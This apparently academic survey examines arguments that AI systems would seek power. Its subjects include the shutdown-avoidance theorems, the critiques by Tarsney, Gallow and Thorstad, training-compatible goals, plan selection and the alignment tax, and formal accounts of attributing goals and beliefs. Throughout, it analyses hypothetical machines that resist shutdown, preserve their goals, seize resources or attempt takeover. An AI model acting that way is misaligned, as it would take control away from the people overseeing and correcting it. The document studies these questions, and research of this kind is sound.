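Turner and colleagues constructed a case where the best action usually does not seek more power, which shows that optimal actions are not power-seeking by definition. One action led to a position with power 3/4 and the other to a position with power 2/3, yet the first was best for only a third of the equally likely reward functions. Similarly, walking to the corner shop by way of the railway station gives a person more possible destinations along the way, but it is a detour for most people who need milk.

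### What the agent has to know

Suppose the machine in the shutdown example does not know about C. It thinks that staying on can only lead to B, so it stays on only if it ranks B above A. It does so in three of the six rankings, so the share of rankings in which it stays on falls from two thirds to one half. The difference is due to the ranking C, A, B. A machine with this ranking would do best to stay on, but it shuts down because it does not know that C is available.

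The opposite mistake would make a machine more likely to resist. If it wrongly believes that staying on also offers a fourth state, D, and each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, it will stay on in three quarters of cases. An engineer who knew the machine's real options and the exact distribution of its goals would get both predictions wrong unless she also knew what options the machine believed it had.

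Turner and colleagues discussed this gap. Anyone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning one, so a winning policy exists, but we would not normally say that they have the power to win. In the paper's example, an agent can go left, where it can easily reach either of two final states, or right, where there are three. But two of the states on the right each require one specific action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows everything can expect a reward of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that has not found the two rare actions can expect only 1/2 on the right, so it does better on the left. Turner and colleagues therefore defined a second measure of power, based on the best policy that the agent knows about.

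The main theorems do not mention knowledge, because an optimal policy is optimal given the true probabilities. An agent that follows one acts as though it knew its real options, whether or not it represents them. We could therefore read the theorems as results about behaviour alone, and a large enough table of instructions could follow an optimal policy without having anything like a belief. But to predict that a new machine will resist an engineer, we need a reason to think that its policy will be close to optimal in that situation. The usual reason is that the machine has a model of what it can do and what would happen as a result. That model functions as a belief, while the only desire the theorems require is a ranking of outcomes.

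### Power as a wider set of lotteries

The agent in a Markov decision process adds up rewards over time. Tarsney wanted a more general result, so he used decision trees, in which an agent reaches an outcome through a finite series of choices and chance events. A strategy for the tree gives each outcome a probability, so choosing a strategy means choosing a lottery over outcomes. Tarsney describes each position in the tree by the set of lotteries available from it, and a position gives more power if it offers a wider set.

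He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random from any distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not make a utility function more or less likely, every range of utility functions must be possible, and the agent must be almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

Suppose such an agent has to choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Tarsney proved a result for each of four definitions of power:

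| One position gives more power than another if… | Convergence |
| --- | --- |
| it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more | strict |
| it extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction | absolute |
| it meets the first condition after we exchange the names of some outcomes | weak |
| it meets the second condition after we exchange the names of some outcomes | strict |

The absolute result holds because the agent can get a slightly better lottery in the stronger position than the best one available in the weaker position, by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. An agent with almost any goals will therefore choose the stronger position, and will even accept a small loss or risk to reach it.

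Tarsney applies the first definition to survival. If the machine could bring about state A by staying on and doing nothing, staying on would let it choose any of the three states. The two thirds of machines that prefer B or C would stay on, and the rest would be indifferent. If half of the indifferent machines also stayed on, five sixths of all the machines would do so.

Tarsney also treats information as a form of power, so his account involves the agent's beliefs. Suppose a burglar faces a safe with a million possible combinations. She can dial the right one, but until she knows which it is, any combination she picks has only a one-in-a-million chance of opening it. Once she learns the combination, she can open the safe for certain. In Tarsney's framework she has gained power, because the probabilities in the tree can reflect what she knows. Under Turner and colleagues' main definition,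 she already had the power to open the safe before she learned the combination.

### Where power gives no ranking

Tarsney proved that no ranking of positions by power lets us predict, for all decisions, that agents will usually choose the higher-ranked position, unless we know more about the agent's goals than his three conditions specify.

His proof amounts to the following choice. Some friends are picking one of ten restaurants by drawing from a hat that contains one ticket for each. Before the draw, one friend may either remove a ticket or add two tickets for a restaurant of her choice.

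- If she is easy to please and dislikes only one restaurant, she should remove its ticket. She is then certain to be happy, whereas adding tickets would leave a one-in-twelve chance of the restaurant she dislikes.
- If she is hard to please and likes only one restaurant, she should add tickets for it. This gives her a three-in-twelve chance, whereas removing a ticket would give her a one-in-nine chance.

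A veto is more useful than a boost in the first case and less useful in the second. Whether a random agent is more likely to choose the veto depends on how many agents are easy to please, which Tarsney's conditions leave open. This limitation comes from the distribution of goals rather than a gap in the agents' psychology, since both diners know their options and choose perfectly.

This difficulty would not arise if she could name the restaurant. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, and no position has higher expected utility for any agent. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks that convergence will be more informative about AI systems with a good chance of nearly absolute power than about systems in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and seeking power is risky. Even with a good chance, a machine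 might not seek power if an outcome with high utility was already likely, or if the attempt itself would reduce its utility too much. Its own estimate of its chances would also matter, because it might attempt a takeover that was bound to fail if it overestimated them, or never try if it underestimated them.

One agent can have power without leaving anyone else with less. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. Proving that a machine would seek power therefore does not by itself prove that it would try to take power away from people.

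### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow draws a more reassuring conclusion from similar methods. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that we know nothing about her desires. He thinks it reasonable to ask why Sia must have desires at all, since so much of our technology performs tasks without them. But he grants for the sake of argument that she has desires and that they are a random sample of all possible desires.

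His model gives each possible world a number for how well it would satisfy Sia. Before we learn anything about her, we have the same expectations for every world, and learning how much she likes one world tells us nothing about the others. A world includes what Sia does, so she may care whether state A comes about because she shut down or because she stayed on and did nothing. If we count these as two outcomes alongside B and C, and each of the four is equally likely to be her favourite, staying on is best in three quarters of cases rather than five sixths.

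Gallow first proves that, for any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more options some may still be likelier choices than others. He counts a means as convergent if Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing it from n options, which is a much weaker standard than being likely to choose it. He finds three biases:

- Sia favours options that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over many worlds, and averages are rarely extreme, so a gamble is less likely to come out as the best of several options. (It is also less likely to be the worst.) This result requires a further assumption about the shape of the distribution.
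- She favours options that allow her more choices later.
- In many simple decisions, she favours keeping her present desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that would make her choose a. If the three results are equally likely to be her favourite, keeping her desires is best two thirds of the time, just as staying on was in the shutdown example.

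He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, which are the other items on Bostrom's list. A bias towards having more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Her bias makes her more likely to play, because roulette can lead to further choices.

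Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

One reply to Gallow is that his models contain no actions like improving technology, which put an agent in a better position to act later. His result about pairs of options technically covers every decision, including ones with such actions. But when Sia has a series of choices to make, the options in that result are complete plans, and we cannot tell what she will do first by comparing them two at a time. The shutdown example has three plans: shut down, stay on and choose B, or stay on and choose C. A random agent is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but the best plan begins with staying on two thirds of the time. Similarly, the best plan in a realistic situation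 might usually begin with improving technology, even if no single plan was more likely than another to be preferred.

The reply is correct about the comparison of pairs, and the bias towards later choices that Gallow himself identifies supports the same point. But the reply does not establish that improving technology is usually the best first step. The results of new technology can be hard to predict, so the bias Gallow identifies against leaving things to chance would count against improving technology. We need to describe the decision in some detail to find out which effect is larger.

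Another objection, also about the distribution of goals, is that real desires are not independent in the way Gallow assumes. A machine that likes a world with a thousand paperclips will probably like one with a thousand and one. If machines tend to have goals like this, which they can always advance a little further, resources may be useful to far more of them than Gallow's random sample suggests.

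### From avoiding shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that even if we accept Turner and colleagues' theorem, it is far from establishing that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

He first considers the result about shutdown. If a machine were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not easily stop it, but the result does not show that a machine would try. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but they did not prove this. Power in their sense is only the ability to achieve a range of goals, and a machine might want that ability in order to save the whales.

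His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of many harmless states in which the machine does nothing but count sheep. The machine can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If ten such states replaced A in the shutdown example, there would be twelve states, including B and C. If each were equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on would be best in only one sixth of cases. With enough dream states, Dreamland would be best under almost every reward function.

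Thorstad sees two possible responses. We could accept that most machines would go to Dreamland, but then we could remove the danger by telling them about it. Or we could say that a sophisticated machine would regard all the dream states as much the same. He has some sympathy with this second response, but it would mean we could no longer predict what a machine will do by counting states. The response seems right to me for a machine whose goals concern the outside world, since it wouldn't care which sheep it was counting. But it relies on an assumption about the goals machines will have, and the theorem was supposed to work without one.

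Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Counting other crimes he could commit, such as blackmailing or murdering her, increases the number of rearrangements under which he would commit a crime, but does not make him any more likely to be a criminal. Similarly, most rearrangements of a machine's values would make it resist shutdown, but we can infer little from this about how likely training is to produce a machine that resists.

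Turner and colleagues can fairly reply that they were describing what to expect without further information. Thorstad adds some, since he expects a superintelligent machine to have learned enough about morality to conclude that removing itself would be better than disempowering humanity. This part of his objection does depend on psychology, because drawing that conclusion means forming a belief. If Hume was right that beliefs alone do not motivate, training would also have to give the machine a desire to act on that belief.

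Otherwise, Thorstad's objections and Gallow's do not depend on whether machines have minds. Someone could accept that Dreamland is a problem for the theorem whether they think machines have real desires or only rankings. The psychological doubts are about whether the machine maximises utility, how patient it is, and whether it has an accurate view of its options. Better evidence about how a machine plans could settle some of these doubts, but it would not show what the machine was planning for. We could also know exactly how training distributes goals and still make bad predictions if we were wrong about what the machines knew.

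### A definition in terms of policies

Arbital, an online reference site with articles on AI alignment, defines instrumental convergence without mentioning desires. We divide the policies a machine might follow into two classes, such as those that acquire resources and those that do not. We then take every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long, in some simple language, that would work as a utility function and that a machine could compute in a reasonable time. Acquiring resources is instrumentally convergent if, as far as we can judge, the best policy that can be found is in the first class for at least 90 per cent of these utility functions.

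The 90 per cent threshold is arbitrary, as Arbital says, but it is much higher than the other standards. Staying on would not count as convergent in the original shutdown example, where the figure was two thirds. It would count if staying on left nine outcomes available and shutting down led to a tenth, with each equally likely to be the machine's favourite. The definition also requires the policy to be the best one for the goal, not merely better than doing nothing, whereas Bostrom's wording leaves the comparison open.

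Counting short programs gives a different distribution of goals from counting rearrangements of rewards. A goal such as "make as many paperclips as possible" is easy to write as a short program, whereas a list of arbitrary rewards for billions of unrelated states would not fit into 1,000 bits. This makes the definition more plausible for goals that people would recognise, but it still does not describe how machines acquire their goals. About half of all strings of up to 1,000 bits are exactly 1,000 bits long, so before we remove the unsuitable programs, most of those counted are at or near the maximum length. The definition gives no reason to think that training would be equally likely to produce each of them.

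Arbital, like Bostrom, does not infer that an agent has a separate drive for every useful means. For example, aeroplane passengers buy tickets only to get somewhere and need not enjoy buying them.

The definition also includes something like an expectation, because to find the best policy for a utility function, the machine has to estimate which outcomes each policy would lead to. Arbital adds that a machine will not see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more of its goals with more computing power.

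It also mentions that a machine could acquire the same habit without this understanding, if training reinforced whatever behaviour had brought it more computing power. But as with the sea squirt's larva, we would then have less reason to expect the habit to carry over to new situations, such as a chance to get money or electricity.

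## Arguments without a utility maximiser

The theorems about optimal policies apply to a machine that always does the best thing for its goal. Real systems make mistakes and often settle for less than the best. One way to assume less about them is to let the machine choose in almost any way, as long as we can change its choices by adjusting something. Another is to leave out the machine and look only at the plans it might carry out.

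### Redirecting a decision procedure

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the counting argument of Turner and colleagues from optimal policies to any retargetable decision procedure. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing one of its inputs can redirect its outcome.

In the shutdown example, the machine ends up in state A if it shuts down, and in B or C if it stays on. Let θ be the input we can vary, such as a list of scores for the three states. We write f(off | θ) for the chance that the machine shuts down when its input is θ, and f(on | θ) for the chance that it stays on. As before, the orbit of θ contains every input we can make by rearranging its entries.

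The procedure is n-retargetable from off to on if, for each orbit, we can find n rearrangements that meet three conditions:

1. Each of them turns every input that favours shutting down into one that favours staying on.
2. The rearranged inputs are still ones the machine could have.
3. Two different rearrangements never produce the same input, even if they start from different ones.

Turner and Tadepalli proved that if a procedure is n-retargetable, every orbit contains at least n times as many inputs that favour staying on as inputs that favour shutting down. The proof matches inputs as before, but each input that favours shutdown now has n partners. The third condition ensures that no two of these inputs share a partner.

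For a machine that picks the state with the highest score, two rearrangements work: swapping A's score with B's, and swapping A's score with C's. The argument also covers machines that do not maximise anything we would call their goal. The table shows what three procedures do with the scores 10, 5 and 0. The first picks the highest score, the second picks the lowest, and the third, a satisficer, picks at random among the states that score at least 3.

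| Scores of A, B, C | Highest score | Lowest score | Satisficer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 5, 0 | off | on | even chance |
| 10, 0, 5 | off | on | even chance |
| 5, 10, 0 | on | on | even chance |
| 5, 0, 10 | on | on | even chance |
| 0, 10, 5 | on | off | on |
| 0, 5, 10 | on | off | on |

The machine that picks the lowest score stays on in four of the six cases, just like the one that picks the highest. The satisficer favours staying on in two cases, and the other four are ties. (Turner and Tadepalli say that their satisficer also strictly favours the larger set in two thirds of the arrangements, which doesn't match their own figures.) The theorem still holds, because it compares only the inputs that favour one side or the other. It also holds for a noisy machine that usually picks the best state but sometimes a worse one. More generally, it holds for any procedure that decides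 only by the expected utilities of its options, provided the options it has by staying on include n copies of those it has by shutting down.

The input can be a dial setting instead of a list of scores. One of the paper's examples amounts to a machine with a dial numbered from 1 to 6, which shuts down if the dial is at 1 and stays on otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the outcome from shutting down to staying on, so the machine is 5-retargetable, and five of the six settings keep it on. A machine that always shuts down, regardless of its input, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

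This restates the safety argument in functional terms. The machine's "goal" is whatever input redirects the outcome, whether or not the machine represents that outcome or cares about it. In Christiano's example of a language model that pursues whatever its user asks about, the prompt would be such an input. The restatement depends on what the machine would do if the input were different, so it is not purely behavioural. Two machines could behave identically with their present inputs even if only one of them could be redirected.

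This generality weakens the conclusion, because "seeking power" here only means choosing from the larger set of outcomes. Nobody would say that the machine with the dial wants to stay on, and we have no reason to think it would stop an engineer from unplugging it. The safety argument requires a machine that will also deal with new obstacles, and a machine can be redirected by an input without being able to do that.

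### What the input has to control

Turner and Tadepalli applied their theorem to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. Suppose a training method rewards an agent for the items it holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If the agent stays in the first room, a key must be worth more than a sword. If we swap the two values, an agent that can reach the sword will go and get it.

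DQN, an older training method, explored too poorly to get an agent out of the first room. Swapping the values makes no difference to an agent that will never find the sword, so DQN is not retargetable in this way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive methods are often impressive because people can retarget them, and that methods may therefore produce more power-seeking as they improve. They wrote in 2022 that such agents were safe at the time because they could not learn the complicated actions needed to resist their designers.

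So the restated argument still needs something like knowledge. Even the paper's random procedure has some, because it chooses only the final screen of the game at random and then acts so as to reach it, like a driver who picks a random address and has to know how to get there.

The theorem's prediction also depends on what the input controls. Suppose the player has five possible first moves and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the input assigns a reward to each move, and the agent takes the move with the highest reward, four times as many inputs favour the other moves as favour the ladder. The theorem then predicts that the agent will usually die. It predicts survival only if the input redirects the agent among later outcomes, most of which require it to be alive. We therefore need to know whether a machine chooses by looking at consequences before we can say what the theorem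 predicts about it. Turner and Tadepalli accept this limit, and say that machines retargetable only over actions seem less worrying but also less useful.

When a developer trains a machine, the input that redirects it is usually the reward function, which belongs to the training process. We can infer from the theorem how many reward functions would produce a machine that stays on, but not that the finished machine contains a goal or that anyone could redirect it after training. Turner and Tadepalli think that a very capable trained agent may pursue goals it represents internally, and that different rewards would instil different goals, but they label this as speculation.

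### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, examine the goals a machine might acquire in training. Developers do not choose a reward function at random, and a machine may not learn to pursue the one they choose, but its goal should at least fit what it did in training. Krakovna and Kramar therefore consider the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the machine's behaviour in training was optimal.

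In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Its behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end.

Now suppose a trained machine finds itself in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar's argument goes as follows:

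1. Nothing in training depended on the rewards of states the machine had never visited, so we can rearrange those rewards and still have a goal that fits its training.
2. Take any such goal for which shutting down is best. The machine collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states again and again.
3. Swap the reward for shutdown with that of a state it can return to. If the machine is patient enough, carrying on is now best.
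4. If there are n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour carrying on. So shutdown is strictly best for at most 1/(n + 1) of the goals.

With nine such states, then, no more than a tenth of the goals favour shutdown. "Patient enough" has an exact meaning here. Suppose the machine must pass through k other states to reach one where it can stay for good. Discounted as in the earlier theorems, the visits add up to

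γᵏ/(1 − γ)

and the state counts towards n only if this is more than 1. With γ = 0.9 and k = 10 the total is about 3.5, so the state counts. With γ = 0.5 and k = 3 it is 0.25, so it does not.

If the machine is equally likely to learn any goal in the set, these proportions become probabilities. Krakovna and Kramar present this as a simplifying assumption, and it is the weakest part of the argument. On the new CoinRun levels, for example, the agent kept doing something simple that had worked before, which is not what we would expect if its rewards for unfamiliar states were arbitrary. A machine that learned in training to stop when asked might likewise keep doing so in new situations. Alex Turner, the first author of both papers containing the theorems, has written that counting arguments are valid only if they are grounded in a discussion of which solutions neural networks tend to learn.

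The proof also requires that no state from training is reachable from the new situation, that training has not affected the reward for shutdown, and that no reward is negative. If every state had a negative reward, a patient machine would often do best by shutting down to avoid further negative rewards. The proof also assumes that the machine acts optimally for its learned goal, so it relies on the utility maximiser that Turner and Tadepalli had avoided.

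Krakovna and Kramar are more specific than Turner and Tadepalli about the machine's internals. They describe a goal as a set of internal representations of outcomes that the machine favours or disfavours, although their mathematics uses only a reward function. Such a goal is closer to a desire than a dial setting is, but it is still a functional notion, because the proof does not depend on whether the machine is conscious of favouring anything.

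### Danger in the plans

Rob Bensinger, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), argued that the danger does not come from anything mysterious about agents or self-awareness. He asks us to consider all the plans anyone could write down, where a plan is a sequence of actions, and to pick one at random, with the odds depending on its length. We know only that the plan would achieve something extremely difficult, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, for these reasons:

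- Such a hard task usually requires knowledge and technology that could also do a lot of damage.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats.
- People are a potential threat, since they might build a rival machine, and their bodies and whatever keeps them alive are resources.

If he is right, Searle's objection does not apply. A plan printed on paper has no motives, but it would be just as dangerous if a person carried it out without understanding it. Zack Davis, another writer on AI safety, similarly describes instrumental convergence as a fact about reality, or about the space of possible plans, and not about AI psychology.

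Carrying out a written plan may still involve an agent, though. As Soares argued, a plan for a hard task has to deal with results that nobody can foresee, so a plan that worked would probably include building or employing something that could think about those results as they came in.

### How a machine selects a plan

In a January 2026 reply, *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner first separates two claims that Davis's slogan conflates. One is instrumental convergence, which is about what most goals would give an AI reason to do. The other, which Turner calls success-conditioned convergence, is that most plans that would achieve a certain hard goal are dangerous. Bensinger's argument is about plans, so it is not about instrumental convergence as Bostrom defined it, even though Bensinger uses the term.

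Turner agrees that the world limits what any machine can do. He imagines standing in a long corridor with a room of apples at one end and a room of bananas at the other, each behind a one-way door. He cannot eat both in the next few minutes, however he thinks about it. But the layout does not determine whether he will choose the apples, choose the bananas or stay in the corridor.

To predict what an AI will do, we therefore need what Turner calls a plan-generating function, a rule f that selects a plan from the set of possible ones. He thinks that people who locate the danger in the task are tacitly assuming this rule:

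f(Plans) = the plan in Plans with the highest probability of success

A machine could instead follow a rule that never selects an unsafe plan. It would succeed less often, and Turner calls the difference the alignment tax. The tax is zero when safe plans work just as well. Some tasks, such as torturing everyone for ever, have no safe plan, so the danger is in the task itself. Neither Bensinger nor Davis thinks useful tasks are like that.

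Suppose a machine has the task of curing a disease. Its best dangerous plan, which involves seizing the world's laboratories, would succeed with probability 0.9. Its best safe plan would succeed with probability 0.6. The world fixes the gap of 0.3, and the selector decides whether to accept it:

- A selector that only maximises success will choose the dangerous plan.
- A selector that rules out dangerous plans will choose the safe one and fail four times as often.
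- A selector that subtracts a penalty c for danger will choose the dangerous plan only if 0.9 − c is more than 0.6, which means that c is less than 0.3.

Turner's main point is that claims about most plans still depend on how the system selects a plan. To say that a successful plan would probably be dangerous, we have to assign each plan a probability, and that assumes a way of selecting them. One way is to draw plans at random, with probabilities based on their length, and keep one that works. A machine averse to lying would draw from a different distribution, and so would one that hated people.

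Bensinger's random draw also differs from the rule Turner attributes to him. Suppose there are 99 dangerous plans like the one above for every safe one. If we draw a plan at random and learn only that it works, the probability that it is dangerous is

(99 × 0.9)/(99 × 0.9 + 0.6)

or more than 99 per cent. The selector that maximises success ignores these numbers and considers only the best plan of each kind. If the safe plan's chance rose to 0.95, that selector would choose it, while the random draw would still nearly always be dangerous. So an argument from the number of dangerous plans works for one selector, and an argument from the alignment tax works for the other.

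Turner does not argue that advanced AI would be safe. He allows that someone could reasonably conjecture that training a machine very hard for success will by default produce a selector that picks dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. Competition might also favour machines that sacrifice no success for safety. But this would be a claim about which selectors people will build and deploy.

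Bensinger had made such a claim. His post goes on to say that current methods are on course to produce systems more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. He adds in a note that neither is a good approximation, but that we are used to human plans, which are weak and come from brains with a shared psychology. He also says that a safe machine would need some mechanism for choosing from a much narrower range of plans. So Turner's objection defeats the slogan that the danger lies in the plans themselves, and Bensinger's whole argument then depends on the comparison to a random draw, for which the post offers little evidence. In the LessWrong discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one commenter objected to talk of sampling evenly from all the networks that do well in training, because training favours the simple ones, but was not sure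 how much this mattered to Bensinger's point.

### What Turner means by psychology

Turner uses "AI psychology" more broadly than his title suggests, to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action, including its goals, rules of thumb and search methods. By that definition, even a machine that chose its plans at random would have a psychology. He concludes that the safety argument needs an account of how the machine selects its actions, which a functional restatement can provide. This conclusion does not establish that the machine has beliefs and desires in the full philosophical sense.

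Some selectors do have parts that function like beliefs and desires. A real machine has to estimate how likely each plan is to succeed, and that estimate functions like a belief. If the machine wrongly gave the safe cure a 0.95 chance of success, it would choose that cure even if it ranked plans only by their chance of success. The penalty for danger functions partly like a desire.

One reader thought "psychology" was the wrong word because it suggests that machines are like people. Turner agreed and asked for a better title, but later said the word was pretty good despite its flaws. Another reader objected that Turner's definition was not really about decision-making. If a perfect filter stopped a machine from taking unsafe actions, Turner would have to count the filter as part of the machine's psychology, even though it might have nothing to do with how the machine thinks. On this reading,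 "psychology" only means how likely the machine is to follow each policy, so Turner's conclusion could be restated in terms of behaviour.

A third reader asked whether each possible plan corresponds to a possible agent, in which case both ways of describing the danger might be valid. Even if it does, the correspondence alone doesn't narrow down the plans. We would still need to know which agents people are likely to build, and then consider only the plans that correspond to those agents.

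The most substantial reply came from a reader who compared Bensinger's claim with a fact about gases. If two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door and you close it, you will not find more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, because so few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. In principle, you could track the particles and move the door very quickly to let them through in only one direction. But nobody does this, so the number of arrangements is a good first explanation of what happens. The reader thought an AI disaster might have a similarly good first explanation, which is that most programs capable of a very hard task would kill everyone. Showing that someone could in principle select a safer program would not be enough to reject this explanation.

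Turner disagreed somewhat. He replied that, whatever the facts about programs, it is wrong to blame the space of programs instead of how we choose among them. The reader granted that our way of choosing would be at fault, but thought it could still be fair to blame the space of programs, much as we do with the gas. The reader thought the discussion had not settled whether AI is like the gas.

The comparison is fair, but it favours Turner on one point. Developers try to influence which plans their systems choose, by training them and discarding versions that behave badly, whereas nobody who closes the door is trying to sort the particles. The developers' efforts may be far too crude, as Bensinger believes, and a system may choose differently on a task as hard as copying a brain. But anyone who uses the count of dangerous plans as a prediction has to show that those efforts will make about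 as little difference as an ordinary door makes to the gas.

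## Defining goals and beliefs from observed behaviour

Turner concluded that a safety argument needs an account of how a machine selects its actions. Someone who can't look inside the machine can still take Dennett's intentional stance and predict its actions from what it ought to believe and want. Dennett thinks this is justified when the predictions are good. But he left the details informal, such as how rational the machine must be and how much better the predictions must be than those of someone who ignores its goals. Several researchers have tried to define such details exactly.

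For example, a toy mouse starts each run in the middle of a short track, and somebody puts cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. A smell sensor reads "left" or "right" and is correct 80 per cent of the time. The reading sets a switch, and the mouse moves in the direction of the switch.

### A map from states to beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we already know how a machine works physically. With that knowledge, the intentional stance could hardly improve our predictions, so they ask instead whether the machine's workings are consistent with its having certain beliefs and a certain goal. Their definition has four parts:

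1. A physical system with internal states, inputs and outputs. The next state depends on the present state and the input, possibly with some randomness, and the output depends only on the state. The toy mouse has two states (the positions of its switch), two inputs (the readings) and two outputs (the movements).
2. A decision problem with hidden states, known as a partially observable Markov decision process or POMDP. It resembles the Markov decision processes of the power-seeking theorems, except that the agent gets sensor readings and cannot observe the state itself. Here the hidden state is the position of the cheese, and the reward is 1 for moving to it and 0 otherwise.
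3. A map from each internal state to a belief, in the form of probabilities for the hidden states. We map "switch left" to an 80 per cent chance that the cheese is on the left, and "switch right" to an 80 per cent chance that it is on the right.
4. A test. After every input, the belief attached to the machine's new state must be the one that Bayes' theorem gives, and the output must be the best action for that belief.

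The toy mouse passes. When the sensor reads "left", the probability that the cheese is on the left should be

(½ × 0.8)/(½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.2) = 0.8

which is the belief we attached to "switch left". Going left then has an expected reward of 0.8 and going right has 0.2, so the mouse takes the best action. Somebody places the cheese afresh for each run, so the earlier position of the switch makes no difference.

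The same mouse fails if we choose a decision problem in which the cheese stays in one place from run to run. After two readings of "left", the probability that the cheese is on the left should be about 94 per cent. After "right" and then "left", it should be 50 per cent. The switch is in the left position in both cases, so no map from switch positions to beliefs can give the correct belief in both.

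Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent but not correct, so neither result depends on where the cheese is, and the mouse still passes the first test if its sensor is broken. Biehl and Virgo also require exact updating, which excludes machines that only approximate Bayes' theorem.

They call the pair of machine and decision problem an agent. To show that the definition covers more than toy cases, they construct a machine from a known solution to a standard problem. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as its degree of belief in one of two hidden states. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and another otherwise.

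But any machine without randomness passes the test if we can choose the decision problem freely. We can let the hidden state be a copy of the machine's own internal state and set the reward to 1 for whatever the machine does in that state. The machine then updates correctly and acts optimally. On this interpretation, the toy mouse is certain which way its switch points and wants only to move that way.

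### Attributing goals to behaviour alone

The toy mouse could make the same movements with a magnet or a computer instead of a switch. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) attribute goals and beliefs to a system based only on what it does, so they attribute the same ones to all these mice. They start from the system's policy, which covers what it would do after any sequence of inputs, including sequences nobody has observed.

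They combine the attributed beliefs and goal in what they call a teleo-environment. This is an imagined world that responds to the system's actions with sensor readings and sometimes with a success, which the system need not be able to detect. We may attribute the teleo-environment to a system if no other policy would give a higher chance of at least one success. For the toy mouse, we can imagine a world with a single run, where success means reaching the cheese. Following the sensor gives an 80 per cent chance of success, and no other policy does better. (If there were endless runs, a mouse that moved at random would also be certain to succeed eventually.)

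Beliefs in this sense can be odd. Consider a variant of the paper's example with two runs, in which the second piece of cheese is on the left if the mouse got the first piece and on the right if it didn't. The sensor reads "right" on the second run in either case, and the mouse cannot tell whether it got the first piece. An observer who saw only the readings and movements would give an 80 per cent chance that the second piece is on the left. The mouse still goes right, which is the best policy for getting at least one piece, because the second piece is on the left only if the mouse already has one.

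We can make sense of this by saying that the mouse updates its beliefs as though it had not yet succeeded, and is now certain that the cheese is on the right. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. We can instead keep the observer's more ordinary belief by changing the goal so that only the first success counts. Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips behaves similarly, because further work matters only if the machine has not yet succeeded.

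The formal companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. One direction of the proof uses a world where any departure from the policy reduces the chance of success to zero. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot uses the same device, which works equally well for a rock. A random policy can also be optimal, for instance when nothing the system does affects its chance of success, but other policies are then equally good. McGregor and colleagues therefore doubt that behaviour alone can distinguish agents from everything else.

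They admit that their framework cannot yet identify which attributions are better or more natural, although Dennett holds that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer lies in the limits of real systems, such as limited memory. These limits also create difficulties, since the best policy for a system with no memory may be random, and we cannot always attribute beliefs to it that update consistently.

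The framework also treats beliefs as the same if they describe the same state of the world. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without having worked out that the square of that number is 49, but the framework has no way to represent this. This could matter for safety, because a machine might have all the information it needs to prevent its own shutdown but not yet have worked out how to do it.

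### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea that attributing goals to a system should help us predict its actions. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares a prediction that assumes the system pursues a certain goal with some degree of skill with one that treats every action as equally likely.

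We first need to know what an agent with a given utility function U would do. The measure should not assume perfection, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of expected utility that a policy could reach. For each level, they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in other respects. These are the model policies. In a single decision, a model policy chooses action d with a probability proportional to

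exp(β × expected utility of d)

where β represents skill. If β is 0, the policy is completely random. As β grows, the policy comes closer to always choosing the best action.

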